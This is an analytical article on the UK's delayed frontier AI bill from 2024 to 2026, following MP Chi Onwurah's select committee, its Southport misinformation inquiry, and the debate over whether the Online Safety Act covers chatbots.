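# Chi Onwurah and the UK's promised AI bill, 2024 to 2026

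## The promise of an AI bill and the MP who came to scrutinise it

Before the July 2024 general election, the British Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Labour won, but by December 2026 its government had not introduced a bill to create them. Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP and former engineer, has pressed her own party's ministers about the delay. Since September 2024 she has chaired the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (since September 2026 the Science and Technology Committee), a cross-party group of MPs that examines the government's work in this field but cannot make law. The press has called the promised law the AI safety bill and the frontier AI bill, among other names. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the bill was to cover only those models and their developers.

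### From a voluntary agreement to a pledge

The promise of an AI bill grew out of an agreement that had no legal force. In November 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed with several governments to submit frontier models for safety tests before release. The AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, was responsible for the testing in Britain. It was a research team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), not a regulator. Its staff could ask companies for their models, but no law required companies to provide them.

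The rest of British AI policy regulated AI at the point of use. In a March 2023 white paper, the Conservatives left AI to the existing regulator of each field, so that the financial regulator, for instance, would deal with AI in banking. This works well enough where the harm depends on how someone uses the tool, but it leaves a gap where a model is dangerous in itself, because no existing regulator is responsible for models themselves. Ministers knew of this gap, and in February 2024 they wrote that they would legislate for the most capable models if voluntary measures fell short. In April the Financial Times reported that officials had begun to draft something. Both steps appear in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), its last report on the subject before Onwurah took over.

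Labour's version of the promise was unconditional. The Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology* reports that around the time of the Bletchley summit, Peter Kyle, then the party's shadow science secretary, wanted to make companies report their intention to train models beyond certain capabilities, test them under independent oversight and protect them with strong information security. In February 2024 he spoke of a statutory code that would oblige companies to share their testing data. Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* later cited this plan as a clue to what the bill might contain. By June he was promising to "require the Frontier AI labs to release their safety data", and the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney quoted this back at the government in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025).

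Labour made the pledge in *Kickstart economic growth*, a chapter of its 2024 manifesto, where it promised to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the same sentence, it promised to ban sexually explicit deepfakes, a measure Kyle left out of his later accounts of the AI bill. The party put this, its one sentence on AI safety, near promises to clear planning barriers for data centres and speed up regulators' approvals. Ministers later presented the bill as helping the industry as much as restraining it.

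A King's Speech opens each session of Parliament, and ministers write it to announce the bills they plan to introduce. On 17 July 2024 the King told peers and MPs that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful AI models. In its published text, *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), the Prime Minister's Office put the names of planned bills, such as the Employment Rights Bill and the Tobacco and Vapes Bill, in brackets beside the relevant passages, but put none beside the sentence on AI. A promise to "seek to establish" a law is also weaker than a promise to introduce one. Bird & Bird's lawyers found nothing about the law's contents in the speech or its briefing notes, and Euronews (2024) reported that DSIT expected to consult but had set no timetable.

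Nine days later Kyle, by now the cabinet minister in charge of DSIT, filled in some of the blanks. His written statement to MPs of 26 July, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), dealt mainly with a plan for growth that he had asked the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford to draw up. On the law he wrote that the proposals would be "highly targeted". They would apply to a small number of developers, with an eye to "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today", and would create no new rules for people who merely use AI. "We will shortly launch a consultation on these legislative proposals", he added, meaning that DSIT would publish its plans and invite comment before it brought a bill to Parliament. (Olney's article dates to the same day a sentence beginning "We remain committed to bringing forward AI legislation". The written statement does not contain it.)

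Feryal Clark, one of Kyle's junior ministers, used the word "shortly" again in the autumn, but in November the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) still could not tell whether a consultation would appear before the end of the year.

Kyle renewed the promise on 6 November 2024, at a Financial Times conference on AI, this time saying that the law would come within the next year. Reports disagree about a longer deadline he also gave. According to the newspaper's own account, which survives in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*, he said that MPs would see the bill in the current parliament, which could run until 2029. Tech Monitor instead reported the current parliamentary session, which would normally last a year or two. The Financial Times hosted the conference, so its wording is probably more reliable, but Kyle could be held to the one-year promise sooner.

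The day before, Kyle had made his first appearance before a select committee as a minister, in the House of Lords. According to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), he opened with his priorities and achievements, covering research spending, data centres, digital public services and the coming action plan for AI, but did not mention the AI bill. This suggests the bill was a lower priority, although an opening statement is short and he may have been saving the news for the conference.

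### What Kyle wanted the bill to do

By November 2024 Kyle was describing a bill with two purposes. It would turn the voluntary testing agreements into a legal duty, so that companies such as OpenAI would have to submit frontier models to government testers. It would also change the standing of the AI Security Institute, which ministers could reorganise or close without asking Parliament because it was a team inside a department. In his July statement Kyle had offered the institute a statutory basis and a permanent remit. In November he said it would also become an arm's-length body, with "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens".

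Kyle wanted to limit the bill to these two purposes. Computing reported that he assured technology firms he would not let it become a "Christmas tree bill", Westminster slang for a bill on which everyone hangs a favourite cause. By then, the bill also left out some of his own earlier ideas, such as the duty, which he had listed in 2023, to tell the government about a planned training run.

The evidence from 2024 is mixed on whether the testing agreements needed the force of law. In May the committee noted reports that the institute had struggled to get access to leading developers' unreleased models, and called this a major concern "if accurate". In November Kyle said the code was "working". Access may have improved in those six months, or a minister who depended on the companies' goodwill may have seen no benefit in complaining about them in public. The case for a legal duty does not really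 depend on which is true, because companies can stop following a voluntary code when it becomes inconvenient, and the government has no remedy when one of them decides that a test would take too much time.

Everything in this account of the bill comes from speeches, a short written statement and press reports. The government never published a draft or opened the consultation. Even the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank advising on the bill, had to take the bill's two aims from the media. So nobody outside government can say whether ministers would have identified the most powerful models by the computing power used to train them or by their performance in tests. Kyle also did not say in public what a company would have risked by refusing.

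### What a select committee can do about it

Parliament uses select committees to scrutinise government departments. The House of Commons appointed this one to examine DSIT's spending, administration and policy. Its eleven members in the 2024 parliament were seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, so most of the members who would ask about Labour's promise had stood for election on it.

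The committee's members choose their own subjects, take evidence in public and publish reports with recommendations. They can summon witnesses and call for documents. They have no formal power to compel a fellow member of Parliament, so ministers attend by convention, though a refusal looks bad and is rare. The chair can write to a minister and publish the letter and the answer. When the committee reports, the government owes it a written reply, normally within two months. But ministers can reject every recommendation, and only they can introduce a government bill. A backbench MP can propose her own bill, but it seldom becomes law unless the government finds time for it.

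An exchange from December 2023 illustrates what these powers yield. Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who was then chair, asked Michelle Donelan, Kyle's Conservative predecessor, whether to expect an AI bill in that session of Parliament. She replied "No", according to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Clark pointed out that her own white paper had foreseen a law requiring regulators to have regard to the government's AI principles, and he asked how a bill of a single clause could stifle innovation. Donelan thought a one-clause bill would be "very peculiar". She said it took about a year to legislate, and the next set of models would be out within six months. Clark did not secure a bill, but he got her reasons for waiting on the public record, along with her concession that every government would "have to legislate eventually".

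His committee's final report on AI came out on 28 May 2024, during the election campaign. The MPs recommended that the next government "stand ready to introduce new AI-specific legislation" if existing regulators and voluntary commitments proved insufficient. They also wanted ministers to state the criteria that would trigger a decision to legislate, and to report to Parliament against them every quarter.

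The reply took more than seven months and came from a Labour government elected in the meantime. The committee published it on 10 January 2025, also under the title *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). The MPs had asked for readiness, and ministers committed to consult "shortly" on binding requirements for the handful of companies at the frontier, according to the summary in Wiggin's *Governance of AI*. They kept the Conservatives' arrangement of leaving the rules for AI in use to existing regulators. They again promised the institute a statutory footing, but described its role as "leading voluntary collaboration with AI developers". That phrase is odd beside a promise of binding requirements, and it leaves open who would have enforced them.

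### An engineer in the chair

The reply went to a committee with a new chair, Onwurah, whom MPs had elected on 11 September 2024. She was born in Wallsend, on Tyneside, in 1965, went to school in Newcastle and took a degree in electrical engineering at Imperial College London in 1987. She worked on hardware, software and telecoms products for about two decades, in Britain, France, Denmark, the United States and Nigeria. Her last job before politics was head of telecoms technology at Ofcom, the communications regulator.

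Onwurah has represented Newcastle in the Commons since 2010 and was a shadow minister for all fourteen years of opposition, with briefs including cyber security, open government and the digital economy. She shadowed the science minister from 2020 and sat on the committee for a few weeks that spring. When Labour took office, Patrick Vallance, formerly the government's chief scientific adviser, became science minister, so Onwurah now questions the holder of the post she used to shadow.

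Her views on AI before 2024 were mostly about algorithms already being used on people. "Algorithms aren't above the law", she told the Guardian in 2016, in an interview that International Business Times' *Labour calls for more scrutiny and greater transparency of tech firms* picked up. She argued that the law already governs what algorithms do, because the companies that use them have to obey employment and competition law. Labour wanted closer scrutiny of how they did so. In *We must end the use of biased algorithms to process visa applications*, Onwurah (2019) attacked a government department for making life-changing decisions with opaque software. She called the lack of a regulatory framework against algorithmic bias "highly concerning" and set out Labour's plan for a digital Bill of Rights, which would give people ownership and control of their data.

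Connected by Data, a campaign group that had been working with Labour on technology policy, made a similar case in April 2023. Its LabourList article, *Labour must resist Tory deregulation of AI*, called for enforceable individual and collective data rights and for independent regulators. The main example was a worker whose performance an algorithm judges against targets that nobody has explained.

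Kyle's bill would not have helped that worker or the visa applicant, because he had ruled out new rules for those who use AI. Given her record, Onwurah might have been expected to ask for a broader law, but in the autumn of 2024 she had less reason to press for one because she thought the narrower bill was on its way. Jackson reports that she later told the Guardian she had understood the bill to be "coming soon" when Kyle made his pledge in November. Before the end of the year, her committee had opened an inquiry into the false claims that spread online around the Southport riots that summer.

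## The inquiry into misinformation after the Southport riots, 2024 to 2026

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old murdered three children in Southport, a seaside town north of Liverpool. Within hours people on social media were calling the killer a Muslim asylum seeker and giving him a false name. Merseyside Police said the next day that the name was wrong. They could say little else, because the law restricts what anyone may publish about a suspect who is under 18 or awaiting trial. Over the following days rioters in several parts of the country attacked mosques and hotels that housed asylum seekers.

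*Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's report on the inquiry that followed, puts the reach of false or unfounded claims about the attacker at 155 million impressions on X between 29 July and 9 August. An impression is one display of a post on a screen, so one heavy user can account for many. Across social media, users saw the false name about 420,000 times. The report also gives the name a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion, about 25 times the British population, but this figure means little because it adds up the followers of every account that used the name, whether or not they saw it. The name's appearance in X's "Trending in the UK" list and among TikTok's suggested searches is more telling, because the companies' own software was showing it to people who had not looked for it.

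### The witnesses

Onwurah's committee opened its inquiry in November 2024. The MPs asked how social media companies' business models had helped the claims to spread, and what part was played by recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which posts each user sees. They also asked what generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, might do in a similar crisis, and whether the Online Safety Act helped. That 2023 law, which Ofcom enforces, makes platforms manage illegal content and content harmful to children. SCL's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee launches inquiry into social media* (2024) notes that Ofcom had already said the riots showed the role algorithms can play in driving divisive narratives. The Free Speech Union, a campaign group, objected in its written evidence that the committee's questions assumed such harm and went well beyond what anyone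 had demonstrated.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee held four evidence sessions between January and April 2025 and received more than 80 written submissions. It heard first from Muslim and migrant organisations, a Sunderland councillor, a BBC correspondent and researchers. Ravishaan Muthiah of the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants described "superspreaders" who carried false claims to new audiences, but he wanted the committee to look beyond the technology. He said X had carried the message and asked, if pigeons had carried it, "would we blame the pigeons?" Google, Meta, TikTok and X gave evidence in February, and specialists in advertising and fact-checking in March. Ofcom, the Information Commissioner and the online safety minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, appeared at the last session. According to the transcript, Onwurah opened that session by declaring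 that she and Ofcom's witness, Mark Bunting, had once worked together at Ofcom.

The companies said they had acted quickly. Meta had removed 24,000 posts for violence and incitement and another 12,000 for hate speech. TikTok had taken the false name out of its suggested searches on the evening it appeared, though it admitted that it would have liked to be faster. These are the companies' own counts, and the removals are hard to judge without knowing how many posts stayed up. The committee had some evidence about those posts. Meta's Oversight Board, set up by the company to review its moderation, found that Meta had wrongly left up three posts from the riots. Campaigners who checked 1,060 posts from five prominent accounts on X found that only 0.1% carried a Community Note, the correction that X relies on its users to write. Bunting said Ofcom did not think companies were responding "sufficiently,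 consistently or effectively" to events of this kind.

Meta also changed its policy while the inquiry was under way. In December 2024 it told the committee that its work with independent fact-checkers was a "key part" of its approach to misinformation. A month later it announced it would drop them in the United States and use a system like X's. It had no plans to do the same in Britain "at this stage".

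### From advertising income to viral falsehood

The committee begins its explanation of why false claims spread with advertising, which brings in about 98% of Meta's revenue, 77% of TikTok's and 68% of X's. Advertisers pay for attention, so a platform earns more the longer its users stay, a point nobody disputed.

A recommendation algorithm uses a person's past behaviour to predict which posts will hold their attention, and moves those posts up the feed. The MPs could establish how this works in general but not in detail. They asked several companies for a high-level description of their algorithms and did not get one. Meta sent some written explanation and TikTok sent an infographic, while X had published part of its code in 2023 but nothing as complete since. Outside researchers have similarly little information, and mostly have to infer how an algorithm works from the posts it shows.

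The argument depends on whether false and hateful posts hold attention better than other posts. Several researchers told the committee that they do, because outrage and surprise keep people scrolling. The MPs also cited a study of Facebook around the 2020 American election, in which misinformation got six times more clicks than factual news. But clicks on American election stories cannot show how much an algorithm helped spread a rumour about a murder that much of Britain was already reading about. The MPs acknowledged that it is difficult to establish whether recommendations cause harm, and Jones confirmed that policy in this area had been made without full evidence.

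All four companies replied that harmful content is bad for business because advertisers do not want their brands beside it. The companies also said their algorithms are designed to reduce it. Ofcom partly agreed, telling the committee that chasing engagement can cost a service revenue in the long run. This defence is reasonable where advertisers can see what they are paying for, but often they cannot. Automated auctions sell much online advertising space as a page loads, and the British advertisers' trade body told the committee that an average campaign involves 9,000 websites.

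Channel3Now, a website that posed as a news channel, helped spread the Southport claims. On the day of the attack it published the false name alongside genuine police statements, and within an hour 270 accounts on X had mentioned the name. Check My Ads, a group that investigates the advertising industry, thought it "likely" that Google's systems had helped the site earn money from the story. Google said it had cut off the site's advertising income on 31 July, two days after the attack. It did not answer the committee's questions about how much it or the site had made.

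The evidence that the platforms themselves profited is weaker. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told the MPs that Southport had been "profitable for X and the other platforms". His organisation estimated that the accounts of certain right-wing figures could have earned X £27,976 a day in advertising. X, Meta and TikTok denied profiting. Even if the estimate is right, the sum is tiny for a company of X's size, and it seems unlikely that anyone there would have left the posts up to earn it. More plausibly, the ranking software promoted the false name by running as it does every day, without anyone making a decision about Southport.

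The committee claimed "overwhelming evidence" that online activity, including amplification by algorithms, played a key part in the violence. That seems fair for online activity in general, although another Commons committee had also blamed the vacuum left by a lack of official information. The claim is too strong for the algorithms, because the MPs asked the government in the same report to commission research into how far recommendation systems spread harmful content.

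### The report of July 2025

The committee published its report on 11 July 2025, and Onwurah presented it to the Commons six days later. Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2025) records that she spoke for the committee and for "everyone impacted by the long shadow of social media misinformation".

The MPs based their recommendations on five principles:

- **Public safety:** companies and government should work together against misinformation that algorithms accelerate.
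- **Free and safe expression:** neither ministers nor companies should be arbiters of truth, and any restriction should be necessary and proportionate.
- **Responsibility:** users are liable for what they post, and platforms for the systems that circulate it.
- **Control:** users should have a say over their data and over what they see.
- **Transparency:** public authorities should be able to examine the technology.

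Much of the Online Safety Act was not yet in force during the riots, but the committee concluded that full enforcement would have made little difference. The Act deals with content that is illegal or harmful to children, because the previous government had dropped the bill's provisions on legal material that might harm adults. It would have covered explicit calls for violence and the stirring up of racial hatred, but generally not a false claim that the killer was an asylum seeker. The Act also made it an offence to send a message knowing it to be false and intending it to cause harm, but this is difficult to prove. Police arrested one X user over the Southport claims but did not charge them because there was not enough evidence.

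Jones disagreed and told the MPs that the Act would have made a "real" and "material" difference because Ofcom could have insisted that platforms take down illegal posts. She was probably right about the incitement, which was a serious problem in the later days of the riots. But spreading the false name did damage without breaking the law, and the committee had the better case on that point. Meta, TikTok and X could not tell the MPs what the Act would have changed when asked.

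The committee wanted independent researchers to have full access to the platforms' algorithmic systems. If the researchers found significant harm, the companies would have to publish their plans to address it, and Ofcom could fine those that failed to comply £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. Platforms would have to assess the risks of legal but harmful content and give users a button to delete the data behind their recommendations. Ofcom would create a new category for small, high-risk platforms, because TikTok had said that much of the Southport misinformation on its service began elsewhere.

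The most contentious proposal was to make platforms demote misinformation identified by fact-checkers when it could cause significant harm. The MPs reconciled this with free expression by leaving the posts up. Someone would still have to decide what was false, and the committee had heard that fact-checkers can be slow and inconsistent. Fact-checkers could have done little about the false name on the evening of the attack, because the police had not yet denied it. They could have acted on the denial from the next day, before most of the rioting.

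The MPs proposed a new regulator for digital advertising, independent of industry money, or failing that, wider powers for Ofcom. Companies that trade advertising space would have to check who their customers were, as banks do. The committee had little faith in self-regulation after the closure of the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an industry scheme to keep advertising money away from harmful content. By its own figures, the scheme had cut the share of adverts supporting such content from 6.1% to 1.7% in three years. It closed in 2024 after Elon Musk, the owner of X, took legal action against it.

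Generative AI played a smaller part in the events of 2024. The committee cited two hateful images on Meta's platforms that were "likely AI-generated", and an analyst's view that Channel3Now was probably using AI to assemble its stories. The chapter on AI is mostly a warning about the next crisis. One company told the committee that a system to produce and target disinformation would cost $400. The MPs recommended a law giving generative AI platforms the same kind of duties as other high-risk services. Providers would have to report to Ofcom on the risks of their products' answers, explain their safeguards, protect children and label AI-made media with permanent watermarks.

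The committee's proposal differed from the AI bill. Kyle had promised to require developers to submit frontier models for testing, which would have applied to a handful of companies. The committee's law would have covered what a service shows or tells its users. A small company that ran a companion chatbot on another company's model would have had duties under the committee's law but not under Kyle's bill.

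### The government response and Onwurah's reply

The committee published the replies from the government and Ofcom on 17 October 2025. Ministers agreed with most of the diagnosis and little of the treatment. Wiggin's *Social Media, Misinformation and Harmful Algorithms* called the government response "a classic of its genre", and found that much of it defended Ofcom against the committee's criticism. (The law firm also wrote that the MPs had called for platforms to be treated as publishers. In fact they described platforms as "curators" and asked the government to state its position.)

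The government and Ofcom rejected new duties on misinformation and algorithms. MLex's *UK government, online regulator reject call for tougher rules for algorithms* (2025) reports that both considered the existing powers in the Online Safety Act sufficient. This does not answer the committee's point that, however well Ofcom enforces the Act, it leaves out most legal misinformation.

The committee's proposal for new obligations on small but risky platforms was rejected. Ofcom already had a task force for these platforms, which had engaged with more than 25 of them by the time of the committee's report. The MPs also wanted a legal category for them, because the Act's extra requirements depend on a platform's number of users.

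Ministers accepted that there was a problem with digital advertising but rejected the proposed remedy. They said they would keep the matter "under review", according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026). They worried that new measures might "unduly undermine the value that advertising brings" to other industries, and pointed to existing bodies, including the Online Advertising Taskforce. This answer was weak because DSIT had told the committee during the inquiry that the taskforce's remit did not cover platforms' commercial practices. Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary papers, describes a July 2026 letter in which Onwurah told Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, that the taskforce had taken no visible action on money made from legal but harmful content since its last meeting, in November 2025.

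Ministers rejected the proposal for a law covering generative AI platforms, saying that the Online Safety Act already regulated AI-generated content and services. They also referred to the work of Ofcom and the AI Security Institute. The institute was an odd choice because it tests advanced models and has no power over what chatbots tell the public.

Onwurah said she was disappointed. PoliticsHome's *More Southport-style attacks without action on misinformation, warns committee* reported her reply and said that "several" recommendations had been rejected. The committee opened a follow-up inquiry in March 2026. In May, however, it wrote to the government that ministers had accepted almost all its conclusions but rejected almost all its recommendations for change, according to Digital Watch's *UK committee urges stronger online safety protections*. The MPs asked ministers to reconsider the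 report and to legislate in the new session of Parliament. They also had new evidence from Meta, which had told them that its algorithm could reduce engagement with a post by ranking it lower, as Beyond the Vote records, so at least one large platform already had the means to do what the committee wanted.

### Whether the Online Safety Act covers chatbots

In April 2025 the committee had asked Ofcom and the minister about generative AI on the same day and got different answers. Bunting said that chatbots were among the areas where "the legal position is not entirely clear". Jones said that "the Online Safety Act does cover generative AI", because it was designed to be technology-neutral. The MPs complained of "contradiction and confusion" and said they expected ministers and senior Ofcom officials to be fully aligned.

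Both answers are defensible, because the Act does not mention generative AI by name. It regulates services on which users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. Ofcom had explained this to companies in an open letter of November 2024, which the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, reproduces. Ofcom wrote the letter after an American teenager who had formed a relationship with a chatbot died, and after users of a chatbot platform made bots that imitated two dead British girls, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey.

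Whether the Online Safety Act covers an AI product depends on how the product works. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that a platform has the same duties for an AI-made picture posted by a user as it would for a photograph. A chatbot that searches several live websites counts as a search service, and one that lets users share their chatbots or conversations counts as a user-to-user service. But a chatbot that answers one person in private, using only what it learned in training, may fall outside the Act unless it produces pornography.

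Even a service covered by the Act may have no duty for its own chatbot's output. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* points out that user-to-user services have to act on content their users generate, and the output of a chatbot the company controls is not user-generated. So a platform might have to remove a user's illegal post but have no equivalent duty when its own assistant produces the same words.

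Onwurah raised this in the Commons on 12 November 2025. Westminster Brief's *Online Safety* quotes her as telling ministers that her committee had heard "conflicting evidence". She asked when the Act covered advice from a chatbot. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister at DSIT, had just told another MP that "some chatbots" were in scope, and he repeated to Onwurah that these were the ones with live search or user-to-user engagement. According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025), he added that the government was still reviewing the Act's scope and that Kendall had commissioned work on it.

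His answer was much closer to Ofcom's position than to Jones's statement in April. It also undercut the government response, published less than four weeks earlier, in which ministers had used the Act's coverage of AI as a reason not to legislate. Onwurah's committee was right on this point, because the Act covered only some generative AI services and the MPs had asked for a law that covered them all.

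### Ministers turn to chatbots

After that, ministers spoke about chatbots mainly as a danger to children. In an answer of 8 December 2025, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Narayan wrote that the government was considering how chatbots interact with the Act. Kendall had told Parliament the same that week and urged Ofcom to use its existing powers to make chatbots safe for children.

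By the summer of 2026, chatbot regulation was one part of a much larger online safety programme. Kendall replied to questions from Onwurah in a letter that the committee published on 1 July, a week before Kendall was due to give evidence. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Secretary of State* (2026) lists the regulation of AI chatbots among the measures she discussed, along with a ban on social media companies offering services to under-16s. She planned to lay the ban's regulations before Parliament by the end of the year and have it fully in effect by early 2027. Ofcom would be able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. Kendall also promised further measures in July and was "strongly minded" to set default social media curfews for 16- and 17-year-olds.

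The committee had repeatedly raised concerns about protecting children, but the ban would do little about the cause the committee had identified in Southport, where the false claims also spread among adults. Age limits and curfews also would not require any developer to let the AI Security Institute test a frontier model before release. That requirement still depended on the AI bill, which ministers had been putting off since the winter of 2024.

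## The bill is postponed and Onwurah presses ministers, December 2024 to July 2026

Kyle was still promising the bill when he first came before Onwurah's committee as a minister, on 3 December 2024. Onwurah said that she and Kyle had worked together in opposition on some of the policies he was now carrying out. She asked what the committee should hold him to account for in six months' time. According to the transcript, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024), Kyle named research, digital government and technology that gives citizens more power. The AI bill came up only near the end, when Allison Gardner, another Labour member, asked what would be in it.

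Kyle said he would only write the companies' existing commitments, which he called the voluntary code, into law: "I am merely putting it on to a statutory footing." He thought no politician could go on television and justify leaving such powerful technology to a voluntary arrangement. He also repeated his plan to make the AI Safety Institute an arm's-length body, so that no minister, "including me", could meddle with it.

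Kyle wanted to keep the law narrow because AI would affect almost every part of the economy. He feared that a law that "tries to name every possible use of it" would lead to over-regulation, so existing regulators would deal with AI once companies had released it. He told the MPs that the government had asked every regulator to assess how AI would affect its field. He later added a clarification to the transcript that doesn't mention these assessments, only "working with regulators" so that they have the right expertise.

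Gardner worried about gaps between the regulators. In health care, for example, one body approves an AI system as a medical device and another inspects the hospital that uses it. She wanted to know who was in charge when responsibility passed between them. Onwurah suggested that Kyle write to the committee about it.

### From "shortly" to "in due course"

On 10 January 2025, in their reply to the committee's 2024 report, ministers again promised to consult "shortly" on binding rules. The government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan that month, and Onwurah was among the MPs who questioned Kyle about it in the Commons on 13 January. The plan put innovation first and made little mention of safety, as Jackson notes. In February unnamed Labour sources told the Guardian that the bill would not appear before the summer.

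By March Onwurah was no longer sure the bill was coming soon, and she told the Guardian so. DSIT replied that it was still refining its proposals and would launch a public consultation "in due course". That wording set no date, and eight months had already passed since the government said "shortly". The department still had an "ambition to bring forward AI legislation", but it now said the proposals would "incentivise innovation and investment", whereas in December Kyle had justified the bill by pointing to the power of the technology.

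### A letter about copyright

In June 2025 the Guardian reported that Kyle was planning a "comprehensive" bill for the next session of Parliament, covering copyright as well as safety. That meant a delay of at least a year. It also contradicted his promise to technology firms the previous autumn that he would not let other causes be added to the bill. Copyright was the fiercest argument about AI in Parliament at the time. Writers and musicians objected to companies training models on their work without permission, and peers had repeatedly sent a separate data bill back to the Commons over the issue.

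On 10 June, Onwurah signed a joint letter to Kyle with Meg Hillier, chair of the Liaison Committee, which brings together select committee chairs, and Caroline Dinenage, chair of the culture committee. They complained about a working group on AI and copyright that the government wanted MPs and peers to join. The letter was not a demand for the AI bill, although the file attached to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Joint letter from the Chairs of the Liaison Committee* (2025) has "re AI Bill" in its name.

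The invitations to the chairs had gone to generic inboxes on a Friday evening, and by the time of a broadcast the next morning the government was assuming they had accepted, according to a summary of the letter from the Liaison Committee (2025). The chairs called this "haphazard at best" and worried that people would confuse the group with the select committees' own work on the subject. On 19 June, Kyle apologised for not consulting them first and said that DSIT would run the group, according to a summary of the Liaison Committee's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025).

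The letter gives an idea of the difficulty Kyle took on by widening the frontier AI bill, though it is not evidence that Onwurah was pressing for that bill. The leading developers had already agreed to safety tests in principle, whereas the creative industries and the AI companies had agreed on very little. Putting both subjects in one bill meant that legislation on safety tests would have to wait for progress on the harder subject.

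### Kendall's answer

Kyle had said in November 2024 that the law would come within a year. He left DSIT in September 2025, and the year ended two months later without the law. His successor, Liz Kendall, told the committee on 3 December that her priorities were "completely in alignment" with his.

In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Secretary of State* (2025), Onwurah raised the AI bill at question 81 of 83. Gardner had just asked about AI assurance, the business of checking other companies' AI systems, which the government wanted to encourage. Onwurah asked whether an AI bill would come before assurance, "yes or no". Kendall answered that she had in mind particular problems that might need a law, not "a big all-encompassing Bill".

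"That sounds like a no", Onwurah said.

Labour's manifesto had promised rules for a handful of companies, not an all-encompassing bill. Kyle had also rejected a law covering every use of AI, but he saw that as a reason to write a narrow one. In her answer, Kendall ruled out something like the broader bill of that June and did not address the narrow bill.

She did have chatbots in mind. Her officials had found that the Online Safety Act did not cover all of them, and she said she would legislate to close the gap if she had to. She gave the MPs a date for a full report on copyright, 18 March 2026, but no date for frontier AI. Onwurah ended the session by asking her to write to the committee about the future legislative programme.

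### The arguments in Westminster Hall

A week later MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they cannot vote. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who had secured the debate, urged the government to bring in an AI bill. According to Hansard (2025), Onwurah told him that Kendall had promised legislation wherever it was needed, "although she did not commit to an AI Bill", and that the committee would hold her to that promise. Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives, said Kendall had suggested there would be no generally applicable AI law in this Parliament. Kendall had not mentioned any period, so Onwurah's version is more accurate.

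Onwurah accepted that British law already applies to AI. Her question was whether the threats from AI also call for new rules, and she drew on the history of the internet. Britain had refrained from regulating it in order to support innovation, she said, and "large consolidated companies" had largely taken it over, leaving it less creative and less safe than people might want. She declared an interest because she had worked at Ofcom at the time. (She put the reluctance to intervene down to Conservative governments, but Labour was in office throughout her time there.)

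This is a good argument against waiting, since rules are harder to impose on companies that have already grown large. It is less useful for deciding which law to pass. A duty to submit frontier models for testing would do nothing to stop a few companies dominating AI, and competition law or a wider law on AI services would fit her example better than Kyle's bill.

Anneliese Dodds, another Labour MP, argued more directly for the original promise. She wanted a bill that required developers to have frontier models evaluated before release and to be open about safety, and she did not fully accept the government's view that companies were keeping to their voluntary international agreements. She also cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 72% of people said proper regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. That figure supports regulation in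 general, but it doesn't show whether people want tests for frontier models or, say, rules on deepfakes.

Narayan, the junior minister for AI, replied that existing regulators should deal with "the vast majority of AI" at the point of use, where he thought the risks arose and action was most practical. He listed the laws that already applied, including those on data protection, equality and competition. Onwurah's committee was not united behind a law on the technology itself. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat member, had made a similar point to Narayan's, comparing such a law to regulating the wheel rather than the car.

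Narayan's argument is strongest for AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, because equality law already forbids discrimination whatever method an employer or bank uses. But even there, the law may have little effect. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP and equality lawyer, told Narayan she knew of no British case about the kind of algorithmic bias she had described.

But Labour's promise concerned the AI that fell outside "the vast majority". Kyle had intended to regulate most AI at the point of use and to have a separate law for frontier developers, so the bill would have left the policy Narayan was defending in place. The worry that technology changes too fast for legislation also applies less to a narrow bill than to a broad one, because Parliament could require companies to hand over their models and leave the AI Security Institute to update the tests.

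The government's concern about growth is more convincing, since a compulsory test could delay a product or persuade a company to release it in another country first. The effect would depend on whether the companies were already doing what they had promised, because the bill would have changed little for those that were.

Spencer attacked the government on different grounds, saying it had "repeatedly kicked" the can down the road and that the uncertainty was putting off investors. He also warned against following the European Union, whose AI Act sets rules for many uses of AI according to their risk. Kyle had not proposed that, so the warning did not apply to Labour's original bill. Spencer did not say whether he wanted that bill. Ministers could have ended the uncertainty by publishing the bill or admitting they had dropped it, but Narayan did neither. He said he would keep Parliament informed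 about "any consultation ahead of bringing forward any legislation".

### The search for gaps

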